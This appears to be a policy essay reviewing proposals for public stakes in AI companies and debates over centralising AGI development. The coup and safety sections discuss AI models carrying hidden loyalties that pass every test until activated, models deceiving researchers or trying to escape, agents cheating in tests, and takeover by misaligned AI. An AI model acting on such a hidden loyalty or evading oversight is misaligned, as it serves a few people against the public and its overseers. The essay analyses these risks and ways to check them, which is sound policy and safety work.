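That is a good reply as long as a government that loses an election has to leave office. A president who wanted to ignore the result has so far needed soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and many of them might refuse, whereas AI systems doing their jobs might obey. Drago and Laine's argument therefore seems stronger as a warning about what happens once a government no longer needs people to enforce its orders than as a prediction about ordinary budgets.

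The danger is also greater if a few companies make huge profits, because a government can then fund itself by taxing only them, much as an oil state relies on oil revenue. It couldn't do this if their margins were thin. The four companies in Goldstein and Salib's scenario earn $400 billion in total, so a government would still have to raise most of its money from the rest of the economy.

### Taxes, windfall clauses and public shares

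The simplest way to share the income from AI is to tax it. The alternatives include public ownership of shares in AI companies and a promise by the companies to give away very large profits.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes that AI developers sign a binding commitment to donate part of their profits, for the benefit of humanity broadly, if those profits ever become so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The paper measures profits against world output. Developers would sign early, while a windfall still looks unlikely and the commitment costs little. In return, they would gain goodwill from the public and their staff.

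A company that promises to share windfall profits before it has any may later find the promise expensive to keep. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, with any excess to go to its nonprofit, but dropped the cap before it had made a profit. A windfall clause would need someone with the right to sue and a legal form that a board could not simply amend.

The table shows how much each of these methods would raise on its own if AI companies had revenue of $2 trillion a year. The first row assumes that the companies pay out all their profits.

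| Source of public income | Raised at a 40% margin | Raised at a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership of 10% of the shares | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit tax of 21%, the US federal rate | $168 billion | $21 billion |
| Sales tax of 10% | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Windfall clause of 20% on any company's profit above 1% of world output | Nothing | Nothing |

The windfall clause raises nothing here because it applies only to a firm's profits above 1% of world output, or $1.1 trillion, and the whole industry earns only $800 billion even at a 40% margin. The clause is insurance against an extreme outcome and is otherwise a poor source of money.

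The corporate tax already entitles the United States to a larger share of the companies' profits than owning 10% of their shares would. But this comparison overstates the tax's advantage, because companies can deduct many of their investments or move profits abroad, and a fast-growing company may pay little tax for years while its shares become more valuable. The sales tax raises the same amount at either profit margin, but customers would pay much of it through higher prices.

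Publicly owned shares pay the most when the market is least competitive, which is also when customers are worst off. With a 40% margin on $2 trillion in revenue, the companies' costs are $1.2 trillion. If competition cut the margin to 5% on the same services, customers would pay about $1.26 trillion, saving $737 billion. A fund with 10% of the shares would lose about $74 billion, a tenth of what customers would save.

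With half the shares, the ratio would be only two to one. If more than half of the customers were also foreign, Americans as a group would be better off with high prices. A US fund would pay nothing to an accountant in Kenya replaced by AI, though she might still benefit from cheap AI. The windfall clause has an advantage here because its money is meant to help people everywhere.

### The June 2026 proposals

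OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Including companies that use AI is sensible because they may capture some of the gains as profits if competition leaves developers with thin margins.

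On 5 June President Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI companies, and described a concept in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". CNBC reported that the White House had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate its shares. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the government already had stakes of some kind in 20 private companies, according to Fortune (2026).

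In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested each leading developer give the government 5%.

Anthropic has supported the general idea of a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. But the company was not in talks about giving up shares, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Tech Times presents this as a refusal. It may equally mean that nobody asked, since Trump had told federal agencies four months earlier to stop using Anthropic's products.

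Developers have selfish reasons to offer the public a stake. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Fortune called a public stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing at first, but a government that owned part of a struggling developer might find it harder to let the company fail.

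Other critics feared the government more than the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, said Trump's plan would make "George Orwell blush" (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*).

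The talks had not led to a public stake in any frontier developer by early December. The Congressional Research Service wrote in August that the White House had released no details as of July. Britain has gone further, though on a much smaller scale, with a £500 million public fund that invests in domestic AI startups.

### Senator Sanders's 50% fund

Bernie Sanders introduced a far larger plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate on 18 June. He argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, code and conversations without permission or payment, so the public should share in the proceeds.

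The bill would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would own half of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. The tax would apply to companies with AI receipts above $200 million a year, including makers of AI chips, owners of large data centres and robotics companies. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work first.

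Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. That would be welcome, but it is far too little to replace a salary. The amount could also vary a lot, as Alaska's dividend did when it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

The fund would also need cash for the payout. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. If it sold none, the money would have to come from dividends. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends. Many of them are borrowing to build data centres and could not easily pay that much.

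Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if Congress had come to rely on the payouts for healthcare or housing, a crash would still cause a budget shortfall.

About seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported transferring half the companies' stock, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the idea when they met. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that it takes their property without compensation, while the government would call it a tax.

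### Income without votes, and votes without income

A share in a company normally carries a claim on its profits and a vote, but a government can take one without the other. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic without general voting rights, and a public fund could do the same. A golden share gives a government a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. The Trump administration has one in U.S. Steel. It used the share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

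Sanders's bill would require companies to give his proposed fund half of every class of share, which at Anthropic would seem to include the founders' special voting stock. A commission of seven people would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors it chose could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block most proposals but could not easily pass its own.

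Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but one clause could make that difficult by barring the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their behaviour. The commission could vote to delay a model at OpenAI, but voting for the same delay at Anthropic and Google would probably break the rule. The clause guards against a government-run cartel, but it would probably also stop the commission from bringing about the joint slowdown that many safety researchers want.

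### A regulator that shares the profits

A government that owns part of a developer also decides how strictly to regulate it. Suppose officials want to delay a model for three months, and the delay would cost its developer $10 billion in profit. With a 5% stake, the public fund would lose $500 million, and with a 50% stake it would lose $5 billion. A larger stake would give politicians who had promised every household a cheque more reason to oppose the delay.

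The government already has a reason to prevent AI disasters, because they would harm its citizens, so a share in an AI company's future doesn't supply a new one. Income from the shares only gives the government more reason to approve a release. Votes can have the opposite effect if officials use them to insist on more testing. A non-voting stake that pays income therefore adds a financial incentive to approve releases but no new power to require testing. A golden share provides that power without the financial incentive.

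The conflict would also affect competition. A government with shares in today's leading developers loses money when a newcomer takes their customers, or when an antitrust case forces them to cut prices. Spreading the fund's investments across the whole economy would reduce this problem, since a loss at one company would often be a gain at another. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so it has no stake in the companies that Norway regulates at home.

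A large fund might even cause the problem that Drago and Laine describe. If the Treasury kept the income, the government would depend less on its citizens and more on AI companies, as an oil state depends on oil. Paying the money directly to households would give voters a payment to defend, though Alaska's experience suggests they may not be able to keep it steady.

### The argument over nationalisation

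Some writers think the public should own the developers outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that no government should leave such a thing to a few very rich men. He quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman writes that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building something that dangerous or exaggerating to attract investors, but he favors public ownership in either case.

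Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. This is more plausibly a threshold for one emergency power than permission to kill 50 people, as he treats it, since other laws would still punish smaller harms. His complaint that a company should not choose that threshold for itself is stronger.

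Schneier and Sanders (2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) propose a more limited version in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The government would take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. They cite America's history of developing space and communications technology for the public good. A public owner could shape the models around democratic values instead of profit, and waiting for a collapse would make the companies much cheaper to buy. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they share the senator's fear of concentrated power but reject his 50% fund.

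Thierer opposes every form of government ownership, including small stakes. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that companies would then spend their effort on pleasing officials. His argument draws partly on Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter put in charge of regulating airlines in the 1970s. Kahn concluded that his agency had come to protect airlines from competition, and he helped abolish the agency. Thierer worries most that an administration with a stake in the main AI companies could press them to change their models' answers about politics.

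Thierer's examples fit some kinds of ownership better than others. The U.S. Steel case shows what a government can do with a veto, but a fund with 5% of the shares and no vote could not force a company to keep a plant open. Governments can also bully companies they do not own. Thierer himself describes how the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their news coverage, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic though it owned no shares in the company.

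Full nationalisation would remove shareholders who want an early release, but it would give the president direct control of the models. Whether that would be safer depends partly on whether the government ran one project or several. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation, which can raise money and set safety rules without putting officials on company boards. That seems the better starting point while most people still have work. It would be much less adequate in the world Drago and Laine fear, where a government could cut payments to citizens who have little left to bargain with except their votes.

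## Would one AGI project be safer than several?

A government that nationalised the leading developers could still run them separately or merge them. Centralisation means merging all frontier development in a country or alliance into one project, or closing every project except the leading one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought distinguish this from strict regulation. If officials had to approve every large training run but several companies still trained frontier models, development would not be centralised, because no single organisation would control the strongest systems.

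### Four designs for a single project

| Design | Who trains frontier models | Who has the final say | Who sells access |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government project | The government, and in practice its leader | The project, if anyone |
| Allied partnership | One project shared by the US, its allies and companies | Mainly the US government | The project or licensed firms in member countries |
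| International project | Companies under contract to a treaty organisation | Member states, by weighted vote | Whoever the members choose |
| Pretraining-only project | One project, which stops after pretraining and safety tests | Whoever owns the project | Several competing companies |

The United States could set up a national project without spending trillions of dollars to buy the developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and direct where scarce supplies go. If the project took all the most advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether a president could use the law this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

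Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a slower route in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, the leading companies and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would jointly order a future generation of chips and train one frontier model as a trial. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private developers could still legally train a frontier model, but they would have to wait a generation for the chips, so most would join the partnership or build products on its models.

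Belfield compares the partnership to a plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations under inspection. The partnership would likewise send a model's weights to licensed firms, which would adapt them and sell access. The comparison makes monitoring the firms look easier than it is, because inspectors can weigh uranium and a power station uses it up, whereas a firm that secretly copied the weights would still have the original to show inspectors.

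Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, the national project first on security, and private companies first on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and he says he does not aim to settle the debate. His rankings imply that a national project is more feasible than an allied one but also more dangerous, and he ranks it below even private companies on resistance to misuse.

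The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a treaty organisation in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations, ten times the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

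The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which principles to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the nine founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

MacAskill adds two physical safeguards. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The organisation would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which can let any six of nine holders reconstruct a secret while any five learn nothing. This protects a stored copy better than a model in daily use, because a data centre needs the whole model in memory to run it. The switches work only while the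 host country leaves them connected, and MacAskill suspects the United States would reject them. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrower design, in which a single project only pretrains models and tests their safety. It would have to share models close to the frontier with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or decide which products people may buy. This design would have suited the AI of 2023 better than today's. Much of the progress since GPT-4 has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the companies could keep racing at that stage. The project would also have the newest model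 first.

### Would a merger end the race?

Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several on racing, power and information security. By "Western" they mostly mean American. A merged project would have no domestic rival and so less reason to cut safety work. But they expect the benefit to be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and because the government could regulate separate companies instead. A merger would also end any competition among American developers to be the safest.

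A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States would build AGI in 24 months and China in 30. The United States could then pause for up to six months between human-level AI and superintelligence without losing its lead. Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be especially valuable in that period. A merger would pool a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If a merger made the United States faster at first, the country could go more slowly later without falling behind.

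The table shows how this could work out, with invented dates.

| Scenario | US builds AGI | China builds AGI | Longest US pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| US merges, China does not respond | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| US merges, China speeds up equally | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| US merges, China speeds up more | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
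| US merges and bureaucracy slows it down | Month 27 | Month 30 | 3 months |

Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would probably intensify the race, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. If China speeds up as much as the United States does, the United States gains no extra time to pause, and AGI arrives six months sooner. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips. Hadshar and Davidson accept that they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete, a shortage that US export controls are partly meant to create.

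Belfield thinks an allied project would alarm China less than a national one, because an American president could not easily plan a surprise attack with AI if several governments and companies had to know about it. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of that information with China. The argument about surprise is reasonable, but an allied project would also keep the best chips from China, and Belfield expects China to object.

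A longer lead makes AI safer only if the government uses the extra time to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes a 2024 report to Congress in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A president who had justified merging AI projects as the way to beat China would find it hard to announce a six-month pause just as the merged project was about to succeed.

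### One target or several

Thieves could wipe out a lead by stealing a model's weights. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 20% chance of stealing a frontier model from any one of four companies, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of getting at least one model is

1 − 0.8^4 = 59%.

A merged project would reduce the risk of theft as long as the agency's chance of stealing from it stayed below 59%. It could probably spend more on security than any one company, with help from American intelligence agencies. But Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Its model would also be more valuable to steal, since it might be stronger than any of the four. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several smaller ones.

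The government could also protect separate companies. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and the top two are meant to stop attacks by states. He wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third. At the highest levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, get permission for foreign travel and answer questions about their finances and private lives. A company that imposed these rules alone would lose staff and slow its research, but a law could impose them on every frontier developer.

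Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging AGI projects would be more likely to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have an even stronger motive for one after a merger.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would lose the rivals who might expose its wrongdoing, and it would become closer to the government. A president could pay close attention to one AI project but not to ten, so the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

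Rules could require the project to sell its models widely and stay out of politics. But competition pushes companies to sell their best models, while only a rule would push a monopoly to do so, and its leaders might be able to change that rule. *AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that could control the rest of the world. It describes itself as deliberately one-sided, and accepts that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

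Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and say a higher figure could reverse their conclusion. They also think a well-designed single project would be better than several badly regulated ones.

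They reject the argument that a merger is bound to happen. Rising costs make fewer projects likely, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. One company might still pull far ahead by using its AI to speed up its own AI research. To prevent this, they suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

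In a later exchange below Forethought's essay, Davidson wrote that he had become more worried about races. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. On this view, perhaps some but not all of America's five leading developers should merge.

### More projects, more chances of failure

A reader replied to Forethought's essay with an argument it had mostly left out. Each separate project is another chance of building a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If one such system can cause a catastrophe, three careful projects may not be able to make up for a careless fourth. On this argument, people should take this risk as few times as possible, even without a race.

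Suppose four projects each have a 5% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5%.

If four projects each have an independent 5% risk of failure, merging them into one project with the same 5% risk would reduce the overall risk by 13.5 percentage points. But if the risks are perfectly correlated, either all four projects fail or none does, so the overall risk is 5% with or without a merger.

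The table includes an intermediate case, with a 2.5% chance of a flaw common to all four projects and separate flaws that bring each project's total risk to 5%. The last column shows how much a merger could raise the risk of somebody seizing power before that increase cancelled the reduction in risk from misaligned AI. The calculation assumes that a seizure of power would be as bad as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and that the two never happen together.

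| How the risks are related | Four projects | One project | Extra risk of seized power that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | 5% | 13.5 points |
| Half shared | 12.1% | 5% | 7.1 points |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 5% | None |

Somebody who thinks a dictatorship would be half as bad as losing control to AI should double the figures in the last column.

The real correlation is probably high but well short of perfect. Developers use similar methods and copy one another's discoveries, so a flaw in a common training technique could affect them all. But some AI agents cheated far more often than others in Gray Swan's tests, so similar methods can still produce very different behaviour. A merger could also change the 5% itself, since less domestic pressure might lower it and the loss of outside critics might raise it.

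Davidson replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. If one company found a safe and profitable way to build AGI, it could share the method, or at least its rivals could no longer claim that it was impossible. He expects this benefit to outweigh the danger for the next few years, but thinks the danger could easily become greater than the benefit once AI can design weapons that could end the world. His critic doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

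The two also disagreed about regulation. The critic argued that rules strict enough to control who may train which models, and how, would amount to centralisation. Such rules could reduce the number of gambles as much as a merger would. But Davidson's distinction between regulation and centralisation matters for the risk of seized power, because officials who can refuse a training run do not get sole use of the models they approve.

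Centralisation might also slow progress, which people who want more time for safety research would welcome. A large government project would probably have more bureaucracy and try fewer ideas, but pooling everyone's chips would speed up progress, so the overall effect is unclear. If researchers found that a model was deceiving them, a single project could stop and investigate without needing competitors' agreement or worrying about antitrust law. But a slower American project would lose part of its lead unless China slowed down too, and might then have less time to pause at the most dangerous stage.

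### How AI could make a coup easier

An increase of 7 or 13 percentage points in the risk of a coup would be enormous in an established democracy today. But Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make coups much easier, even for a very small group or one person.

People who seize power illegally normally need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev but failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader who had replaced soldiers, police and officials with obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

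A coup could also begin with a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in a model to serve a particular person or group. An AI developer's chief executive might train this loyalty into a model that the army later installs in its drones. The model could pass every test and behave normally for years, until the executive told it to act. If the model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

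A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could also use thousands of copies to search for software flaws, design weapons, plan strategy and work out how to persuade particular officials. The group's opponents would have only weaker systems to respond with, and might not know that the stronger ones existed.

A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that an attempted coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons and government, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. Treating the two risks as separate therefore understates the danger of a coup.

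### A company, a president or both

| Who might seize power | What they already have | What they lack | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leaders | Control of training and first use of each model | An army, police and legal authority | The government, rival developers and their own staff |
| A head of government | An army, police and legal authority | The ability to train or alter frontier models without help | Courts, legislators, officials and several AI companies |
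| The leaders of a merged national project | Control of training and government power | Very little | Courts, legislators, and their own staff and soldiers |

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first AGI project becomes so much more capable than everyone else that it can dominate the world. It finds such dominance least likely for a private company, because a government can monitor the company and take it over by force. A government project would have no such authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or cut off chip supplies.

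The same note nevertheless argues for a government project over a private one if domination is a real possibility. Corporate boards are designed to run businesses, not to limit political power, and a chief executive with superintelligent AI could outwit or ignore the board. The note favors several democratic governments over one, because the others could object if one of them became authoritarian. It does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

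Forethought's reasoning counts against a merged national project, because its leaders would have the strengths of both a company and a president, with few of the weaknesses of either. Whether a company is safer depends on how fast it gains power. The government can restrain a company that gains power over several years, but it might not notice in time if a feedback loop in AI research gave the company an overwhelming lead in a few weeks.

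Separate companies provide only limited protection against a president. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. A president who wanted help with something plainly illegal would have a harder time, because any company he asked could refuse and tell the public. With a merged project, he would have to ask only one organisation, and he could replace its leaders.

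### Safety features and who could enforce them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. Drawing partly on interviews with experts, she proposes seven features that would make such a project safer. The last column of the table shows who would have to make each one work.

| Feature | What it would do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
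| Information escalation | Get urgent warnings from technical staff to leaders, and protect whistleblowers | Project leaders, and courts if leaders punish a whistleblower |
| Pause protocols | Stop work at set levels of danger, and require evidence of safety before each new stage | Project leaders and the board |
| Oversight board | Approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems | Congress and the courts |
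| Audit and risk monitoring | Check how the project manages risks, and estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage | The board |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals, and plan for theft, military threats and power grabs inside the project | Project leaders |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are keeping AI agreements | Governments that sign such agreements |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do when they carry out research | The board |

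The proposals for warnings are the most detailed. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and after each set increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. OpenAI's original safety policy, from 2023, required tests after every doubling of effective compute, a more cautious threshold than Anthropic's fourfold increase or Google DeepMind's sixfold one.

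For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 for their most urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel could work equally well for reporting a model trying to escape, but because it delivers warnings to the president, it would not help if the warning were about him.

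The oversight board is therefore the most important of the seven. It would consist of technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. But a president could nominate sympathetic members, dismiss others if the law allowed it, or tell staff to ignore a decision. Congress could then cut off funding and a court could order the project to stop, but both would depend on officials to carry out their instructions. Hadshar and Davidson ask what concretely would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it, and say they have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough.

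Checks are more credible when they come from people the project's leaders cannot dismiss. Allied governments could refuse to supply more chips, though this would not disable the ones already installed. Private companies with models only slightly weaker than the project's could help courts and journalists find out what it was doing. The project's own researchers could refuse to work, but that threat would weaken as AI took over more of the research. Congress would have the most influence before the project began, when it could withhold funding until the board was in place.

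### The Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

| Precedent | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | America's bomb programme, including its materials, factories and scientists | Other countries' programmes, or a product that ordinary customers wanted |
| CERN | Particle accelerators too expensive for one European country | Weapons, or anything secret |
| Intelsat | An international network of communications satellites | Its members' military satellites |

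The Manhattan Project shows that the United States can build a new weapon quickly inside one secret organisation. It is a much weaker precedent for merging AI companies, because no American companies were competing to build atomic bombs in 1942. A merged AI project would also take over products that hospitals, banks and hundreds of millions of people already use, whereas the Manhattan Project made a few weapons for one customer.

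The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for accountability. Belfield notes that the government hid the project's funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

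CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better precedent for sharing costs. Its members pay together for machines that none could easily afford alone, and they have built bigger ones step by step, as Belfield proposes for AI clusters. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work, so its members lose little if another country learns from it. Belfield thinks the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that built the F-35, is a closer match for a technology with military uses. The allies share its costs and get limited access to its technology, while the United States gets the most advanced capabilities first. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

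Intelsat, which MacAskill used as his model, is the most useful precedent for sharing control. It began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave an American company, Comsat, 61% of the shares and votes. A permanent agreement replaced the temporary one in 1973, and the United States lost its majority. Forethought recommends a similar time limit for an AGI project, because people could design its permanent governance better with more time to think and advanced AI to help. MacAskill's draft treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

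When the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, it lost some influence over international telephone and television links but kept its own military satellites. An AGI project might control something closer to military power. When the project's treaty expired, the other members would be asking the United States to renegotiate its control of superintelligent AI while half of the project's computing power was on American soil.
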